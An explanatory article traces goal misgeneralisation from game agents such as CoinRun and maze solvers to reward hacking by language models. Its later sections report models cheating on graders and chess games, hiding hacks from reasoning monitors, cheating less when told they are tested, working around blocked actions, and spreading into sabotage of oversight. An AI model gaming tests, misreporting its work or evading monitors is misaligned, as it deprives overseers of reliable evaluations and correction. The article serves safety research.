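| Distance, plus 100 for the flag | 100 | 680 | fault in the reward |
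| 1 per checkpoint, plus 5 for the flag | 5 | 2 | goal misgeneralisation |
| 1 for the flag | 1 | 0 | goal misgeneralisation |

Most Mario agents have trained on some form of distance reward, so if they ran past the flag, they would be doing what earned the most points. In the second row, the better choice depends on the discount factor. At 0.9, the ground ahead is worth only about 80 points, so touching the flag would be better, and an agent that ran past it would be misgeneralising.

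The action list also matters. An agent that can only walk right or jump right can't turn back for a flag it has missed. It also jumps often enough to land on the ledge by accident, so the designer would need to know how often it would touch the flag if the flag were invisible.

### How many exceptions an agent needs

Researchers have since studied how much variety in training prevents goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with the coin placed at random in the last 20% of each training level. Their agent went for coins anywhere in the level, which is encouraging because no training level had a coin near the start or in the middle.

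Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that an agent may still learn the wrong goal even if a few training levels distinguish it from the right one. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from its usual corner in 1% of training levels, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible result can therefore produce such an agent. In two of their three maze games, ordinary training kept producing agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished the two goals. In the third, 1% was enough.

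Abdel Sadek and colleagues address this by training for the worst case instead of the average. An agent's *regret* on a level is the best possible return minus the return the agent gets. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese has moved, even if those levels are rare. A second program searches for high-regret levels and trains the agent on them. The researchers prove that an agent trained perfectly in this way would not misgeneralise on any mixture of the available levels.

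The practical methods don't always achieve what the proof guarantees. When the cheese was in the corner in 99% of levels, they all succeeded and ordinary training failed. But in the game with keys and chests, one method estimated regret so badly that it did worse than ordinary training. A method that only reuses levels it has seen also can't help if none of them is an exception, so someone has to supply exceptions or a program that can create them. For Mario, that program would be a level editor that can move the flag.

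Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to correct an agent after training in the game *CoinRun*. Their program examined 50 altered levels without receiving any reward there and produced two candidate goals, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person chose one, and the agent trained further on it. The agent then got the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 59.1% for a standard agent. A program that pressed random rightward buttons got it in 55.5%, so the standard agent did only slightly better than chance. The method is proprietary and not public, and its agent had practised on altered levels, while the standard agent had not.

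### Goals left over from earlier training

Most studies of goal misgeneralisation train an agent on one task. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on two tasks in a row. An agent might first learn to reach a red cross in a maze, then a black one. They then put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one the agent reached first.

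The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly, given that training had never required them to choose. Brown and Young gave each object a single score and used the scores to predict which object in a pair would be more popular. They were right for 89.7% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. After training on their second goal, the agents were also still somewhat drawn to the features of their first.

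A simple model accounts for this. Each feature has a value, an object is worth the sum of its features, and training on an object raises its features until the sum reaches a fixed level, say 4. Starting from 0, training on a red cross makes red worth 2 and cross worth 2. A black cross is already worth 2, so training on it adds only 1 to each of its features, which leaves black at 1, cross at 3 and red at 2. The red cross is now worth 5 and the black cross 4, so the model predicts that the agent will usually choose the red cross, although its latest training rewarded only the black one.

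The full model also lets some features gain value faster than others. The researchers fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, and it then predicted the choices of agents trained in two. But a version that ignored the order of training did nearly as well, so order seems to matter less than the example suggests. The researchers also trained each agent only once.

In these mazes, shape generally influenced the agents more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite with an agent trained to reach a yellow line. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Both groups used PPO and similar networks, so which feature an agent follows must depend on details such as the objects themselves, and designers can't yet rely on a general rule.

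### Why several goals can fit the same behaviour

The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin may have learned either to go right or to go to the wall at the end of the level. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right, so the wall was not the goal of its movements. But the part of the network that estimates future reward had learned a different substitute for the coin. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of the coin made no clear difference to them.

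An altered game can rule out some explanations of an agent's behaviour, but not all of them. A Mario agent that ran past the displaced flag might have learned to go right, to look for new scenery or to get away from the left edge of the screen. It might also have learned to reach the flag but failed to recognise it on a ledge. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about agents in grid mazes, which can miss a goal because they represent the maze incorrectly. The researchers therefore tried to read the model's internal representation of the maze before judging its moves.

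The definition of goal misgeneralisation also leaves room for judgement. Langosco and colleagues apply the term only when an agent earns a low reward and the pursuit of some goal explains its path better than a fixed set of reactions does. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never define "low". *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measurement shows only how well a chosen model fits the system. A designer can still use such a model to predict where an agent will go next and check the prediction.

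Researchers can sometimes inspect an agent's policy directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as decision trees, which people can read. One tree solved its maze without learning the general task of finding the goal, and researchers could see this from the tree before any test on altered mazes.

Neural networks are harder to interpret, but *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) partly explains how one of the cheese-seeking agents from the original study makes decisions. In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the top right corner, it reached the cheese 71% of the time. For the same walking distance, it was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was closer in a straight line. The agent had therefore learned more than just to go to the corner.

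Mini and colleagues also found 11 groups of values inside the network that tracked the position of the cheese. They could often send the mouse to a place they chose by changing just one value out of 32,768. Moving the cheese itself worked better than changing all 11 groups, so the network must also track it in ways they had not found.

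## Whether the same reward failures appear in language models

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, on tasks such as fixing software. One attempt at a task is an episode, and the model's actions are the words and commands it writes. The reward often comes from an automatic test or a second model that grades the result. Passing the test is a proxy for working software, and a model can sometimes pass without fixing the software.

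The simplest failures look much like those in games, such as the boat circling in its lagoon, where the agent earned points that nobody had meant to give. Earlier in 2026, several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins and gremlins. According to OpenAI's explanation, retold in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), the company had built a reward to give the model a "nerdy" personality, and answers that mentioned such creatures happened to score higher. The trained models mentioned them more, and the habit grew as OpenAI used those answers to train further models.

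### How often models cheat on tests

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, describes its tests of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program. Its program copied the answer that the grading software had already worked out and interfered with the timing.

METR caught o3 cheating in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, and in at least 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR points out that o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, which made the program easier to exploit and may have suggested cheating. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder. A cheating rate therefore depends on the tasks as well as the model, just as a Mario agent's exploits depend on which buttons it can press.

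Models also cheat when they have no honest way to succeed. Palisade Research told models to win against Stockfish, a chess program they couldn't beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs and never won normally. The earlier o1-preview tried to tamper in 36% of 123 runs.

Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the company Gray Swan launched a tracker that puts each model through 25 scenarios and repeats every variant five times. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives a cheating rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), adds that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus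 5.5 both had a rate of 4.1%. But on the benchmark used in peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%.

It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two studies in which they generally did, each with one model family as an exception, and one that found the opposite. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found no clear trend in cybersecurity tests, although every model it examined tried to cheat some of the time.

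### What the reward was for

The boat collected points on every lap, whereas a model gets no reward for its score on METR's tests. METR therefore takes the cheating as evidence that the model learned to cheat in training, on tasks that resembled the tests.

This could have happened in two ways. If the graders used in training could be exploited, the training reward was at fault and cheating earned the most reward. If the graders were reliable, the model may have learned to make tests pass when its developers wanted it to solve problems. These two aims lead to different behaviour only when a test is faulty, so this would be goal misgeneralisation, like that of the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. Outsiders can't score the behaviour with the training reward, so they can't easily tell which happened.

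OpenAI uses the term *reward-seeking* for a model that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research tested o3 for this with an experiment similar to moving the coin. They trained the model on assumptions about what people wanted and what the grader preferred, then tested it on cases where the two conflicted. Rogero reports that o3 strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training went on.

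### Penalising the words instead of the act

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and they often mention a shortcut they are about to take. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report for a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

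If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones fell by only about a tenth. The 61% drop is measured in words, so most of it would have come from the model writing less about each hack it discussed.

A small example shows how a penalty like this can favor silent hacking. Suppose a passed test earns 1 point, an honest attempt passes half the time and a hack always passes. The designer subtracts 0.6 whenever the model's reasoning mentions a hack. An honest attempt then earns 0.5 on average, an openly discussed hack 0.4 and a silent hack 1. Raising the penalty lowers the reward for open hacking, but silent hacking still earns the most. The penalty applies to mentioning a hack instead of to hacking, much as the people who rated the robot hand rewarded the appearance of a grasp.

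In a comparable run at Google, the reasoning was no longer visible to the training signal. The model kept mentioning hacking at a roughly constant rate, which supports the view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it in the other run. This is better evidence than a single case report, but it compares only two runs, which could differ by chance.

Other developers have made the same mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally trained against the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of training episodes. METR had warned in 2025 that penalising the cheating a monitor catches would encourage cheating it can't catch, and suggested using the monitor to find the loophole and then fixing the scoring program.

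### Whether the model knows what people wanted

METR attributes older exploits such as the boat's to ignorance, because the agent had no general knowledge of races or of how people meant the game to be played. That explanation doesn't fit o3, which answered no ten times out of ten when METR asked whether its plan to copy the grader's answer followed the user's intention. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered yes after cheating.

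METR also tested different versions of the instructions for one task, each with a sentence or two added. It ran each version 20 times and counted how often o3 planned to cheat in its first reply. Rogero reprints the results.

| Added instruction | Planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
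| The result will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs each, even the gap between 70% and 95% could be due to chance, so the instructions may have made no difference. In a small independent repeat, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, o3 cheated in 10 of 10 runs, and clearer instructions again didn't help. An instruction with more detail about the situation reduced the cheating to 3 of 10 runs, a drop too large to be due to chance.

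Models that cheated in AISI's tests described what they had done as wrong less than half the time when asked about it. Some called it permitted, which AISI thinks may have been a genuine misunderstanding.

Unlike a Mario agent that sees only the screen, a language model can also change its behaviour when told that it is being tested. On one task, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work is very tentative, according to peralice, but if the result holds up, a low cheating rate in an obvious test may not carry over to ordinary use.

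### Whether cheating spreads to other tasks

The trick that made the platforms blink in Q\*bert is useless in any other game. But a language model uses one network for all its tasks, so what it learns from exploiting the reward on one task could affect its behavior on the others.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a study of reward hacking in its own training environments. According to Rogero's summary, learning to reward hack drastically increased deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Training on human feedback then removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who checked only the chats would have thought the problem was solved.

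In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Sid Black and colleagues at AISI tried to reproduce the wider effect by training four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters on competitive programming problems. The models consistently learned to hack the tests, but the wider misbehaviour appeared only in some models and runs.

It is easier to show that training on one kind of cheating leads to other kinds. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training models on examples of cheating that did minor harm raised successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm from 28% to 78%. Training only on tasks without oversight raised the success rate from 23% to 50% on tasks where the model had to evade oversight. All the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so this is closer to a test on new levels from the same generator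 than to a test on a different game. The models also learned from examples rather than by trial and error.

Anthropic's study describes a remedy called *inoculation prompting*, in which the developer tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still hacks and earns the reward, but the bad behaviour spreads less. Rogero notes that the method has gaps and that nobody understands well why it works. The method has no counterpart in Mario, because a designer has no way to tell the agent that an exploit is allowed.

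### How people notice

OpenAI's researchers could see the boat going in circles, and a score near a million revealed the Q\*bert exploit. METR first looked for cheating by language models in a similar way, by reading the RE-Bench runs with unusually high scores. HCAST scores cannot exceed 1, so a run that cheats can get the same score as one that succeeds legitimately. For HCAST, METR had another language model read the transcripts and then checked the suspicious ones by hand.

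METR compared the two methods on RE-Bench runs of an older model. The search for high scores found three cases and the second model found four, but only two cases were found by both. METR therefore thinks it may have missed many cases, and AISI also treats its counts as lower bounds.

Even a careful reader may be unsure whether a run counts as reward hacking. In one programming task, o3 often wrote code to read the answers from a file, wrongly assuming they were there. METR counted this as reward hacking because it looked like a habit from training, but conceded that trying to read answers that don't exist may not be cheating. peralice at first thought the grader had wrongly flagged some of Fable 5.2's runs, then found that the model had misdescribed the numbers its code used.

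A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals that it is cheating. METR wrote a classifier that OpenAI ran on the hidden reasoning behind 2,752 earlier requests to o3, and METR's reviewers confirmed that the flagged passages described reward hacking. In AISI's tests, though, models often cheated without discussing it. Some considered whether an action was cheating and then took it anyway.

Undetected cheating also makes skill harder to measure. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, the estimate ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR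 counts the cheating. The Q\*bert agent's average score was an unreliable measure of skill for the same reason.

### How well the games foretold this

The game experiments showed years earlier that training finds whatever earns the reward, and that a high score can hide this failure. Some of the parallels with language models are close. In two cases, the designers blocked some actions but left the incentive for them in place. The Road Runner agent found a spot that the network blocking its fatal moves didn't cover. Rogero recounts that when developers at the Qwen Team blocked certain actions that let their coding agents look up solutions, the agents tried other commands to get around the block.

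These failures may have little to do with trial and error in games. Rogero also cites a medical network that learned to detect pneumonia partly by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from, since some hospitals had more cases. It did much worse on unfamiliar scans. The network learned from labelled images, without a game or reinforcement learning, so the common cause may be training on a measurement that stands in for what people want.

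The game results were less useful for predicting what the failure would look like. Game agents knew nothing beyond their screens, so researchers had no reason to expect a model that could describe the intended goal and still cheat, or one that would cheat less when told it was being tested. They also didn't have to worry that an exploit in Q\*bert would make the agent deceive its designers. Someone who knew only the game results would probably have looked for a better scoring formula. METR's suggestion to repair the scoring program is similar. o3 could also be asked not to cheat, which was easier to try but mostly failed.
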